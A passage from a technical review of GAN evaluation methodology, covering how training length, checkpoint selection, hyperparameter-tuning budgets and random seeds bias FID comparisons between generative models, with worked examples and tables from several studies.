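### No neutral unit of length

A fair comparison seems to require equal training, but the CIFAR-10 example shows that two runs with the same number of batches can process different numbers of images. GANs add another difficulty because their two networks need not update equally often.

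Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, compared several losses and several ways of limiting the discriminator's slope. They gave every model the same number of discriminator updates, 100,000 on two sets of photographs and 200,000 on CIFAR-10. Some settings had one discriminator update per generator update and others had five, so on the photograph sets some generators got 100,000 updates and others got 20,000.

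This limit disadvantaged models with a gradient penalty most, because Kurach and colleagues found that those may benefit from the five-to-one ratio. In a separate experiment, they concluded that another 100,000 steps would probably improve these models. Their main advice for people with little computing time was to start with the NS GAN loss and spectral normalization, which limits the discriminator's slope by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value. For people with more computing time, they suggested adding the gradient penalty and training until the model converges.

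Would another unit have been fairer? Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every update costs the same, whichever network it changes. Three ways of making the training of a one-to-one model and a five-to-one model "equal" then give these totals:

| What the two models share | One-to-one model | Five-to-one model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 discriminator updates | 100,000 generator updates, 200,000 in all | 20,000 generator updates, 120,000 in all |
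| 100,000 generator updates | 100,000 discriminator updates, 200,000 in all | 500,000 discriminator updates, 600,000 in all |
| 200,000 updates in all | 100,000 generator updates | 33,333 generator updates |

With equal discriminator updates, a model that makes five of them per generator update gets a fifth of the generator training and 40% less computation than a one-to-one model. With equal generator updates, it gets three times the computation. Comparing models at equal computation is closest to what a user with a fixed budget cares about, but the result depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. The lighter StyleGAN2 ran 4.6 times faster than the original at the same quality, so the two would look very different in a comparison by hours. A gradient penalty also slows each discriminator update, by an amount that varies with the implementation.

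For a fixed number of updates, the number of epochs depends on the size of the dataset. In Kurach and colleagues' study, 100,000 updates with 64 images each used 6.4 million real images, which is about 237 passes through their 27,000 training images of celebrity faces but only about two through their 3 million bedroom images. A discriminator can memorize faces it has seen 237 times, while two passes through the bedrooms may not be enough to learn much about rare kinds of room.

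Taking an early checkpoint from a long run is also a difficult way to equalize training lengths afterwards, because developers plan the settings around the full length. The StyleNAT run on FFHQ began lowering its learning rate after 775,000 of its 940,000 updates. The R3GAN run used a stronger penalty and a higher learning rate for its first 20 million images. A checkpoint from that run at 5 million images would come from this early phase, and it could well score worse than a run planned to end there.

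### When more training makes the model worse

FID often falls and then rises again during training, so one can't train every model until its score levels off and compare the results. The limited-data paper trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ of different sizes. Training began the same way on every subset, but then progress stopped and FID started to rise, sooner on smaller subsets. The discriminator was overfitting. Its outputs for real and generated images drifted apart, and it became less accurate on real photographs outside its training set.

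The paper's remedy was to alter the images at random before passing them to the discriminator. On a subset of 10,000 photographs, stronger alterations reduced overfitting but also slowed learning. Which model scores better can therefore depend on when they are compared. The model trained without alterations may be ahead after a short run because it learns faster, but it falls behind after a long run because it has started to get worse.

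The decline can also be sudden, as in the best-known case, BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet from 2018. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan found in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* that bigger batches gave much better images in fewer steps, but training then collapsed and the images degraded severely. With 256 images per batch, their starting model was stable for a million steps and reached an FID of 18.65. With 2,048, it reached 12.39 but collapsed after 732,000 steps. Their larger and better models collapsed sooner, some before 200,000 steps.

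Brock and colleagues handled this with early stopping, which means ending training before the model gets worse or going back to a checkpoint saved before it did. In these experiments, they reported scores from checkpoints saved just before the collapse. A strong R1 penalty could have prevented the collapse, but it cut the Inception Score by 45%. A heavy penalty had a similar drawback in the Dirac-GAN. Brock and colleagues judged it better to accept a collapse late in training, once the model was already good.

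That was a sensible way to get a good generator, but it makes the score hard to compare, because the score depends on somebody saving checkpoints often and watching for trouble. Someone who retrains such a model as a baseline for a fixed number of steps might stop after the collapse and report a very poor FID. Someone else might report the best checkpoint of the same run, and readers would not know that the method was unstable.

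### The bias of reporting the best checkpoint

Early stopping usually selects the checkpoint with the lowest FID, which biases the reported score downward even if the model is no longer improving. Suppose that FID has levelled off and varies independently between checkpoints, following a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest FID among 20 checkpoints is then, on average, 1.87 points below the mean.

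| Checkpoints scored | Average gap between the best and the typical FID |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The bias is unlikely to cancel out in a comparison, because papers probably differ in how many checkpoints they score and models probably differ in how much they fluctuate. A model scored at 20 checkpoints would appear 0.7 points better than an identical one scored at 5. Longer runs usually produce more checkpoints, so a model trained for longer gets this advantage on top of any real improvement. The gap also grows in proportion to the fluctuations. If one model's FID fluctuates by 2 points and another's by 1, reporting the best of 20 checkpoints makes the less stable model look 1.9 points better, although their typical scores are the same.

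Checkpoints from a real run are correlated, which makes the bias smaller. Successive checkpoints share most of their training, and many GANs are evaluated using a running average of the generator's weights, which smooths out fluctuations. If every pair of checkpoints has a correlation of ρ, the gap between the best and typical scores shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, the best of 20 checkpoints is 0.93 points below the typical value instead of 1.87. Early checkpoints also have FIDs too high to be the best, so a run with 20 checkpoints may effectively have only 5 or 10 candidates.

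Checkpoint choice matters most when the reported gain is small. *Feature Quantization Improves GAN Training* reports a best FID of 3.19 on full-size FFHQ, compared with 3.31 in the StyleGAN2 paper, a difference of 0.12. If scores at independent checkpoints had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the best of five would typically be about 0.12 below the average. The method may still help, and the StyleGAN2 score may also come from a favorable checkpoint, but two scores this close are not enough evidence of an improvement.

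### Choosing on test data or on validation data

Part of the fluctuation between checkpoints is real, because the generator keeps changing and some copies are better than others. Another part is measurement noise, because FID is computed from a finite sample of images and would change a little with a new sample. If the real fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the noise 0.6, their combined standard deviation is 1 point. Of the 1.87 points that the best of 20 checkpoints gains, about 1.20 would then remain on fresh images and 0.67 would vanish.

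Lucic and colleagues used the same images to choose the checkpoint and to score it. Every five epochs they computed FID between 10,000 generated images and the 10,000 test images, and they kept the best value from each run. On CIFAR-10, this meant taking the best of 20 scores per run. They later trained the best setting of each model 50 more times with new seeds and reported the mean, which removes most of the luck in picking the setting. If they also took the best checkpoint of each of those runs, the reported mean is still biased by choosing checkpoints on the test images.

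Hazimeh and Ponomareva divided the CIFAR-10 images into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They computed FID on the validation images every 100 epochs, kept the best checkpoint, and reported its FID on the test images. The noise that lowered a checkpoint's validation FID doesn't carry over to the test FID, as long as they also generate new images for the final score. In the example above, the reported score would reflect the 1.20 real points but not the other 0.67.

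Lucic and colleagues found that FID varies little between samples of 10,000 images, so choosing on the test set probably lowered their scores only slightly. A separate validation set does not fix the larger problem of unequal chances, because real fluctuations in quality during training also favor whoever scores more checkpoints. Hazimeh and Ponomareva scored each run at 5 checkpoints on CIFAR-10 but at 50 on MNIST, where they checked every 10 epochs. They checked less often on the other datasets because computing FID once could take more than 15 minutes. They treated every GAN variant alike on each dataset, so this doesn't bias their own comparisons, but it is another reason not to compare their scores with those of another study.

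Holding out a validation set also leaves fewer images for training, 20% fewer in this case, and a GAN trained on fewer images overfits sooner. Many developers don't hold any out. The limited-data paper computed FID against all the available training images, following the advice of Heusel and colleagues. Choosing a checkpoint by that score would favor a generator that had begun to copy its training images.

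## Do GAN variants still differ when each is tuned with the same budget?

Training two models for the same length of time does not make a comparison fair if the developers of one method tried a hundred settings for their own model and copied the rival's from an old paper. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic and colleagues addressed this problem by trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for every model. The study is best known for concluding that most GAN variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, but its own scores are more mixed. Tuned variants differed by a factor of two or three on some datasets, though no variant was best on every dataset. On the two datasets that allow the comparison, the gaps between tuned variants were smaller than the gap between a tuned and an untuned WGAN.

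### Eight models with a hundred tries each

The study covered a VAE and seven GANs: the NS GAN, WGAN, WGAN-GP, least-squares GAN (LSGAN), minimax GAN (MM GAN), DRAGAN and BEGAN. The MM GAN is the original game, in which the generator minimizes log(1 − D) instead of −log D. DRAGAN adds a gradient penalty, measured near real images, to the NS GAN. BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and its loss is based on the reconstruction error for real and generated images.

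To compare losses, Lucic and colleagues gave the GANs the same generator and discriminator networks, taken from InfoGAN, an older model. None of the seven variants had originally used these networks. BEGAN needed its own discriminator, which they built with about as many weights as the others. They trained every model on four image datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces).

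For each model and dataset, they randomly drew 100 combinations of settings from the wide ranges in this table. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal values using their mean and spread over the batch.

| Setting | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, the same for both networks | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Adam's β1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Discriminator steps per generator step | 1 or 5 | 1 |
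| Batch normalization in the discriminator | on or off | on or off, but off for WGAN-GP and DRAGAN |
| Penalty weight λ (WGAN-GP and DRAGAN) | 0.1 to 100 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Clipping limit (WGAN) | 0.001 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |

BEGAN also had two settings of its own. Learning rates, penalty weights and clipping limits were drawn at random on a logarithmic scale, so a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001 was as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01.

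The wide search alone took 8 × 4 × 100 = 3,200 training runs. The best combination for each model and dataset was then run 50 more times with new seeds, and the paper reports the average FID of those runs. All the experiments together would take about 6.85 years on a single NVIDIA P100 GPU.

Few people have the computing time for that, so Lucic and colleagues also tried a smaller search. They used the results on Fashion-MNIST to pick the narrow ranges in the table, then drew only 50 combinations per model from those ranges for the other datasets. Good settings for the NS GAN carried over from one dataset to another, while WGAN was more sensitive to the change. The narrow ranges may partly explain this, because they fix the number of discriminator steps at 1, whereas the original WGAN used 5, and they put WGAN's original clipping limit of 0.01 at the edge of the range.

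### Recommended settings against tuned ones

A researcher comparing a new method with WGAN could take WGAN's settings from the original paper. Lucic and colleagues tested how much this would hurt performance, using both Adam and RMSProp, the simpler optimizer that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for WGAN.

| WGAN | FID on CIFAR-10 | FID on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings, RMSProp | 161.2 | 216.3 |
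| Recommended settings, Adam | 154.5 | 97.9 |
| Best of 100 settings, Adam | 55.2 | 41.3 |

With Adam, tuning lowered FID by 99 points on CIFAR-10 and by 57 on CelebA. The best and worst of the seven tuned GANs were only 32 points apart on CIFAR-10 and 36 on CelebA. At its recommended settings, WGAN scored 154.5 on CIFAR-10, about as badly as the VAE, which produces blurry images and scored 155.7. If a researcher compared that WGAN with a carefully tuned MM GAN, which scored 72.7, readers would conclude that the Wasserstein loss is far worse. But when each model gets 100 tries, WGAN's FID is 17 points lower.

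Arjovsky and colleagues chose the recommended settings for other networks, where they may have worked well. The problem is that people reuse such settings on new networks and datasets.

Comparing optimizers at a single setting can be misleading. At the recommended settings, Adam beat RMSProp by 118 points on CelebA. But over all 100 settings, the two produced similar distributions of scores, and Lucic and colleagues could not tell which was better.

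### The best-of-k curve

We can also use the results of a search over 100 settings to estimate how well a smaller search would do. The best-of-k curve plots the expected best score after k tries against k, so it shows what score to expect from only 5 or 20 tries.

Suppose a search has produced n scores, sorted from best to worst. Now draw k of them at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. The best draw is the i-th score or something worse if all k draws come from position i or lower in the list. There are n − i + 1 such scores, so the probability is ((n − i + 1)/n)^k. The best draw is strictly worse than the i-th score if all k draws come from the n − i scores below it, and this has probability ((n − i)/n)^k. Subtracting the two gives the probability that the i-th score is the best of the k draws:

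P(i) = ((n − i + 1)/n)^k − ((n − i)/n)^k

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected best score.

Take a search that tried four settings and got FIDs of 40, 60, 90 and 200. For k = 1 each score has probability ¼, and the expected score is the plain average, 97.5. For k = 2 the probabilities are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the expected best is

(40 × 7 + 60 × 5 + 90 × 3 + 200 × 1) / 16 = 65.6

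Trying a second hyperparameter setting lowers the expected FID by almost 32 points without any change to the method. With four settings, it falls to 48.6. If one team tries a single setting of a model and another team tries four, the second team will report about half the FID on average. Picking the best checkpoint of a run usually produces a smaller bias of the same kind, because checkpoints from late in a run usually differ by a few points, while settings can differ by hundreds.

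The curve also matters when methods are not identical, because the winner can depend on the budget. Compare the method above (A) with a steadier one (B) whose four settings gave 50, 55, 60 and 65:

| Settings tried | Expected best FID, method A | Expected best FID, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 4 | 48.6 | 51.9 |

Method B is the better choice with up to three tries, and method A is better with four or more. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found a real example in programs that classify the sentiment of a sentence. Logistic regression, a simple and old method, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 tries, but a convolutional neural network overtook it with more. Reporting only the best score of each after 50 tries would have hidden logistic regression's advantage at small budgets.

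Lucic and colleagues estimated their curves by drawing k of a model's 100 scores with replacement, recording the best, and repeating this 5,000 times. Dodge and colleagues pointed out that the formula gives the average best score exactly, without resampling error. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already derived the expected best of n runs in general form, whether the best score is the highest or the lowest.

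Drawing with replacement can pick the same bad setting twice, which a real search would avoid. If we average over the six possible pairs of different settings in the example, the expected best of two is 55.0, not 65.6. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that, on average, the formula with replacement makes a method look worse than it is, and gave an unbiased version. They also tested bootstrap confidence intervals, which also resample with replacement. With 50 results per model, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at k = 20. They warned that the intervals of Lucic and colleagues have this low coverage too.

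Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) found in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased formula's estimates vary more from one search to the next than the biased formula's. When they compared two text classifiers after 15 to 30 tries each, the unbiased formula gave the wrong winner more often, so they recommended the biased one. With 100 tries per model, the estimates were very similar, so the choice probably matters little for the curves of the GAN study.

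Those curves cover budgets of up to about 70 settings. Lucic and colleagues observed that all the GANs reached a similar best FID with fewer than about 15 settings, and that they could not make a statistically significant comparison on a limited budget. They also found that a "bad" model with a large budget could beat a "good" model with a small one.

The overlap at small budgets is weak evidence that the variants are equally good. With few tries, results depend so much on which settings happen to be drawn that the study could not have detected a moderate difference between variants. The full budget of 100 tries is a better test because luck matters less.

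### Are the tuned variants equal?

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beats the NS GAN. These are the average FIDs after the wide search, with the best score on each dataset in bold.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| NS GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
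| WGAN | **6.7** | **21.5** | **55.2** | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | **30.0** |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

WGAN-GP does much better than the NS GAN on celebrity faces, scoring 30.0 against 55.0 (lower is better), but much worse on digits, scoring 20.3 against 6.8. On CIFAR-10 the two are within 3 points of each other. The variants do differ, but their ranking depends on the dataset, so a comparison on only one dataset can mislead.

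Plain WGAN's results make it harder to defend the claim that nothing consistently beats the NS GAN. WGAN has a lower average FID than the NS GAN on all four datasets. The difference on MNIST, where both models already score very well, is only 0.1 and falls within the variation between seeds, but the differences on the other three datasets are 5.0, 3.3 and 13.7 points. The claim therefore depends on the tie on MNIST. According to the published reviews of the paper by Lucic and colleagues, one conference reviewer asked why the text did not mention that WGAN or WGAN-GP seemed to have the lowest FID across the datasets.

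The NS GAN beats the MM GAN on every dataset, by between 3 and 14 points. Both use the same discriminator loss, so the gap comes from the generator's loss. The advantage that Goodfellow and colleagues expected from −log D remained after a hundred tuning trials per model.

How much would this table change if somebody repeated the whole study? An earlier version of the paper gives a rough idea. In November 2017, Lucic and colleagues published a table based on the same search ranges, and many of its scores differ from the final ones. Half of the 28 GAN scores moved by less than 1 point between the versions. Three moved by more than 10:

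| Model and dataset | November 2017 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP on MNIST | 8.9 | 20.3 |
| BEGAN on Fashion-MNIST | 33.2 | 22.9 |
| LSGAN on CIFAR-10 | 67.1 | 87.1 |

BEGAN went from last among the GANs on Fashion-MNIST to second, and the best model on CIFAR-10 changed from WGAN-GP to WGAN. One possible reason is that rerunning the winning setting 50 times averages out the variation between seeds but doesn't correct for chance in the search that selected it. If the best of 100 single runs was a fluke, its setting will do poorly on average in the reruns, and a better setting will go unnoticed, though a second search may find it.

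The large gap between WGAN-GP and the NS GAN on MNIST in the final version should carry little weight, since it was about 2 points in the 2017 version. Their gap on CelebA looks reliable, at 31 points in 2017 and 25 in the final version. WGAN also outperforms the NS GAN on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA in both versions.

Later papers have sometimes drawn a stronger conclusion from the study than its scores support. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) cites it to suggest that WGAN's early success may have come from a lucky choice of settings and that the exact loss may matter less. A lucky choice is plausible, given how badly WGAN's recommended settings did on new networks. But with equal tuning WGAN still did better than the NS GAN on three datasets, so the study gives little support to the idea that the Wasserstein loss brought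 no benefit. The 2021 paper also describes the NS GAN as close to WGAN-GP with the right settings, which is true for CIFAR-10 but false for CelebA.

In a separate experiment, Lucic and colleagues used simple gray images of triangles, for which a computer can measure how far any picture is from the nearest valid triangle. Precision is the share of generated images that are close to a valid triangle, and recall is the share of test triangles that the generator can closely reproduce. The NS GAN and WGAN achieved the best combinations of the two. WGAN-GP, the best model on faces, was among the weaker ones on triangles. Neither it nor DRAGAN reached high recall, so both missed some of the possible triangles. A reviewer of the paper thought the NS GAN was the clear winner here and wondered why Lucic and colleagues had not said so.

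### What an equal number of tries leaves out

An equal number of tries can favor models with fewer settings to tune. In this search, each model got 100 tries, but the NS GAN had four settings, WGAN and WGAN-GP had five, and BEGAN had six. Suppose a model trains well only if its learning rate falls within the right factor of ten. The search range spans three factors of ten, so one random draw in three succeeds. If the model also needs the right factor of ten for a penalty weight, whose range is equally wide, only one draw in nine succeeds. After 15 tries, the chance of having found no good setting is 0.2% if only the learning rate matters and 17% if both do. After 100 tries, it is close to zero in both cases.

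The advantage for simple models is therefore large on small budgets and modest on the full one. Lucic and colleagues accepted that models with fewer hyperparameters have an advantage and considered it fair, because people who tune models in practice face the same difficulty. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use, but less convincing for the scientific question of whether one loss is better than another, since a good loss with a hard-to-tune hyperparameter would lose for reasons that a better default value could fix.

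The shared learning rate is a harder restriction because running more trials would not remove it. The search always gave the generator and the discriminator the same rate, but Heusel and colleagues had found in 2017 that separate rates gave better scores in all their comparisons. Some variants may have lost more from this restriction than others.

The averages also leave out outlier runs, which were mostly severe mode collapses or training failures. In the final table, this affects LSGAN on MNIST and CelebA. If, say, one CelebA run in ten had failed with an FID of 200, including the failures would raise LSGAN's average from 53.9 to 68.5 and make it the worst GAN on that dataset. Leaving them out is defensible if the user can spot a failed run and start again, but it makes unstable methods look better than they are, and instability is one of the main problems that new GAN losses are meant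 to reduce.

One reviewer asked what would happen if the search started from each method's recommended settings, which might already be close to the best. In the published paper, Lucic and colleagues replied that recommended values differ between datasets and don't exist for all of them. They added that the research community had already tuned several popular models more than others, so starting from those values could be unfair in a different way. Their WGAN results support the need for a search, but they did not test one near the recommended values.

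After reading the authors' response, the same reviewer still listed three limitations: the study used a single architecture, its search was "not completely fair", and very few others could repeat it. The reviewer wanted the paper published but thought its conclusions were too strong. Another reviewer proposed a narrower claim, that with the architecture fixed, the different losses made no statistically significant difference in this setup and on these datasets. Even this claim is too strong for CelebA, where WGAN-GP and the NS GAN differ by 25 points.

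The reviewers were right that the study would take a lot of computation to repeat, although Lucic and colleagues had released their code. That code is now part of *compare_gan*, a library that also contains newer networks and losses.

### Larger images and other networks

Lucic and colleagues warned that their images were small and that larger ones might need bigger networks, which could widen the differences between methods. In 2019, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues partly addressed this by testing two kinds of network on 128 by 128 pixel images of faces and bedrooms. They also tuned the models in a more realistic way, starting with 24 combinations of settings that earlier papers had reported as good, then trying 240 more chosen by Bayesian optimization, which picks new settings based on how earlier ones scored. To limit the effect of luck, they trained each model five times and took the median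 FID.

In that study, Kurach and colleagues found the NS GAN loss "sufficiently stable" across datasets and settings, which agrees with the 2018 study. The method of limiting the discriminator's slope had a clearer effect. Spectral normalization consistently improved the images, while the gradient penalty helped only in some cases. In one of their best-of-k curves, a model with the gradient penalty needed at least six tries to get below an FID of 100, while two tries were enough with spectral normalization. Part of the difference arises because the gradient penalty adds a setting to tune. The comparison shows that GAN variants can need different amounts of tuning even when their best scores are close, and needing less is an advantage for anyone who can run only a few trials.

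The largest gains since then have come from changes that the 2018 study held fixed. BigGAN appeared in autumn 2018, shortly before the study was presented at a conference that December. Synced's *BigGAN* (2018) quoted the DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals as saying it had improved the Inception Score by more than 100 points. Brock and colleagues achieved this gain mainly by using larger batches and networks.

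*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) changed the architecture more thoroughly. Both of its networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and they work on compressed versions of the images instead of pixels. The model reached the best score of its time among generators that produce a 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet image in one step, and it needed 60 epochs, a quarter as many as strong competitors. But larger versions were unstable until the learning rate changed with the width of the network, and the early layers of the generator needed extra training signals. Using one learning rate for all sizes would have made the larger models look worse than they are.

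These results are consistent with the 2018 study, which compared losses within one small network and did not test better ones. But they show that its headline, "Most GANs are equal after tuning," is misleading as a summary of GAN research, because it is roughly right for some losses on CIFAR-10 but wrong for GANs in general.

The loss function can also matter in ways that tuning cannot fix. In stacked-digit tests by Huang and colleagues, R1 without R2 failed across the same range of penalty weights that the 2018 study used to tune WGAN-GP, so more tries within that range would not have helped.

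The 2018 design would be hard to repeat with models of this kind. A single CIFAR-10 run by Huang and colleagues took 32 GPU-days, so testing a hundred random settings would take 3,200 GPU-days for one model on one dataset of tiny images. Lucic and colleagues needed less GPU time than that to test eight models on four datasets, even though their hardware was slower.

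## How much do scores change when only the seed or the scoring code changes?

Lucic and colleagues retrained each tuned GAN 50 times, changing only the random initial weights, and the scores still differed. On CIFAR-10, the NS GAN averaged an FID of 58.5 with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. This standard deviation across seeds, or seed spread, limits how small a gain a single run can show. FID also depends on the code that computes it, and a mismatch in that code can more than double the score of a fixed generator.

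### Seed spread in GANs

Hazimeh and Ponomareva trained each of their tuned models 100 times and reported standard errors instead of standard deviations, which makes the models look far steadier than they are. A standard error measures how precisely the runs estimate the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with 100 runs it is a tenth of the standard deviation. Their standard error of 0.09 for the NS GAN on CIFAR-10 therefore means that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.9 around the mean of 42.1. The table gives means and standard deviations from both studies, with the 2023 standard errors multiplied by 10.

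| Model and images | 50 runs (2018 study) | 100 runs (2023 study) |
|---|---|---|
| NS GAN, CIFAR-10 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 42.1 ± 0.9 |
| WGAN, CIFAR-10 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 49.9 ± 1.1 |
| LSGAN, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 68.1 ± 103 |
| NS GAN, CelebA | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 16.5 ± 0.6 |
| WGAN, CelebA | 41.3 ± 2.0 | 23.4 ± 1.1 |
| LSGAN, CelebA | 53.9 ± 2.8 | 40.6 ± 95 |

Apart from LSGAN, the spread is 2 to 6% of the mean. It can be much larger on MNIST, where WGAN-GP scored 20.3 ± 5.0 in the 2018 study.

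Suppose a paper compares the NS GAN with WGAN on CIFAR-10 and trains each once. In the 2018 study their means differ by 3.3 points, and the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(1.9² + 2.3²), or about 3.0. If the scores are Gaussian, the NS GAN would score better in about 13% of such comparisons, although it is worse on average. The 25-point gap between WGAN-GP and the NS GAN on CelebA is about seven standard deviations, so one run of each would practically always rank them correctly.

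### What the mean hides

LSGAN's mean FID of 68 has a standard deviation of 103 because a few of its runs failed. FID can't be negative, so a spread that wide around that mean can't come from a bell curve. Hazimeh and Ponomareva attribute it to outlier runs but don't say how many there were. They saw no outliers when they trained LSGAN with their learning-rate scheduler, and the mean was 40.9. If the successful runs without the scheduler scored about the same, the published mean and standard deviation fit 6 or 7 failures in 100 runs, each with an FID of around 450.

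On that estimate, someone who trains LSGAN once has a 93% chance of getting an FID of about 41, slightly better than the NS GAN's 42.1, and otherwise gets a useless generator. No single run would score 68, and the median, about 41, would hide the failures. The 2018 entry for LSGAN on CelebA, 53.9 ± 2.8, looks as steady as WGAN's only because it excludes failed runs. Readers need both the typical score of a successful run and the share of runs that fail.

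### Newer models with a critic or discriminator

These were small networks. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) tested a stronger GAN in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*. They trained StyleGAN2 three times on 256 by 256 pixel FFHQ faces and got a score of 6.21 ± 0.23, a spread of 3.7%. They repeated this with three other ways of shrinking the photographs, and the spread was between 1.9% and 3.9%.

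Some recent papers report less variation. *Midpoint Generative Models* (2026), which trains a generator with the help of a critic network, reports FIDs of 2.27, 2.24 and 2.29 for three seeds on CIFAR-10 and takes this as a sign of low sensitivity to the seed. The scores are close, but three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. The measured standard deviation is about 1% of the mean. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6% to 7%.

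### The FID Lottery

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) report the most thorough measurement in *The FID Lottery*, but it includes no GANs. They trained several hundred copies of SiT (Scalable Interpolant Transformer), a diffusion model that comes in four sizes, on labeled ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels. The whole project used about 100,000 H100 GPU-hours.

In the main experiment they trained SiT-B, one of the smaller versions, 25 times with different training seeds. From each trained network they drew 10 sets of 50,000 images, each with a different sampling seed, which fixes the random noise the model starts each image from. The 250 scores for this single recipe ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

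When images were redrawn from a fixed network, FID had a standard deviation of 0.137, or 0.4%. Across the 25 networks, average FID had a standard deviation of 0.438, or 1.3%, so retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as resampling. Papers on image generation that report error bars usually get them by resampling one network, which leaves out this larger source of variation. Ten times as many samples would cut the resampling spread by a factor of about three but would not reduce the spread between networks.

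GANs probably follow the same pattern. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, scored several fixed GANs 50 times each with new samples. The spread was 0.4 to 1% of the mean (4.33 ± 0.04 for StyleGAN), compared with 2 to 6% from retraining in the earlier table. The studies used different networks, so the comparison is only rough.

The ratio of 3.2 also applies only to FID. When Dufour and colleagues replaced the Inception features with those of DINOv2, a newer image network, retraining mattered 4.8 times as much as resampling. For recall, here the share of real images that lie close to the generated ones, retraining mattered only 0.28 times as much. They traced this to how the program defines "close". It draws a ball around each generated image, with a radius that depends on the neighboring generated images, so every new sample changes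 all the balls.

### Where the randomness comes from

SiT's training seed controls the initial weights, the order of the images and the fresh noise that the loss adds at every step. Dufour and colleagues varied one of these at a time and fixed the other two:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.438 |
| Training noise | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
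| Image order | 0.221 |
| None (same seeds, 24 runs) | 0.047 |

They conclude that training noise matters most. That ranking is less certain than it looks, because a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs is uncertain by about 14%, roughly the difference between the top two individual sources of variation. The evidence that training noise matters more than image order is stronger.

A GAN has the same three sources of randomness, since the generator receives new random inputs in each round of training. Lucic and colleagues varied only the initial weights. In SiT, varying the initial weights alone produced two thirds of the full spread in scores, so their 2018 figures for GANs may be too low.

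The effects of the three sources also depend on each other. If they were independent, their variances would add, and the combined standard deviation would be √(0.336² + 0.294² + 0.221²), or about 0.50 instead of 0.44. To test whether some initial weights are better regardless of the other two sources, Dufour and colleagues combined 10 sets of initial weights with 15 combinations of image order and noise. The set with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 combinations. Anyone who tries ten sets of initial weights and keeps the best has therefore mostly found weights that happen to suit one data order and noise, and they may not do as well if the data order changes.

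The last row of the table addresses a concern that Kurach and colleagues raised about GANs. Two runs with the same initial weights and data order can produce different results because some GPU operations are not exactly repeatable, and turning those operations off can make training about ten times slower. In SiT, this made the weights of identically seeded runs differ by 5 to 6%, but FID barely changed. The result may not apply to GANs, where a small difference in one network changes the loss of the other.

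### Bigger models, longer training and lucky seeds

One might hope that the spread disappears in large, well-trained models. Dufour and colleagues trained about 19 to 25 copies of each SiT size for 2 million steps and scored them every 100,000 steps. The spread stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the mean at every size and checkpoint, with a median of 1.3%. For the largest model, the mean FID fell from 27.5 at 200,000 steps to 14.5 at 2 million, and the standard deviation fell with it, from 0.44 to 0.20. The smallest model had the lowest relative spread at the end. (Tuning the guidance scale, a sampling setting that trades variety for fidelity, separately for each run did roughly halve the spread of SiT-B.)

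Late in training, FID improves so slowly that a spread of 1 or 2% between seeds corresponds to a lot of computing time. For each model size, Dufour and colleagues checked when the best seed first matched the score that the worst seed reached after 2 million steps. For the largest model, this took 1 million steps, half the training, and for the two smallest it took 1.6 million.

These are the extremes of about 20 runs, and two runs picked at random would usually differ less. Still, a change of seed alone can produce a 1.3-fold speedup like one a paper might report from a single run of each method. Stopping the unlucky runs early is not a reliable way to save computing time, because the ranking of seeds at 200,000 steps had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61 with the final ranking, depending on the model's size.

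### How large a gap must be

Dufour and colleagues treat a gap between scores as inconclusive below about 1.3% in their abstract, 2% in their advice to practitioners, and 3 to 4% in a passage on model size. The thresholds differ because 1.3% is the spread of one run, while a comparison involves two runs and both vary.

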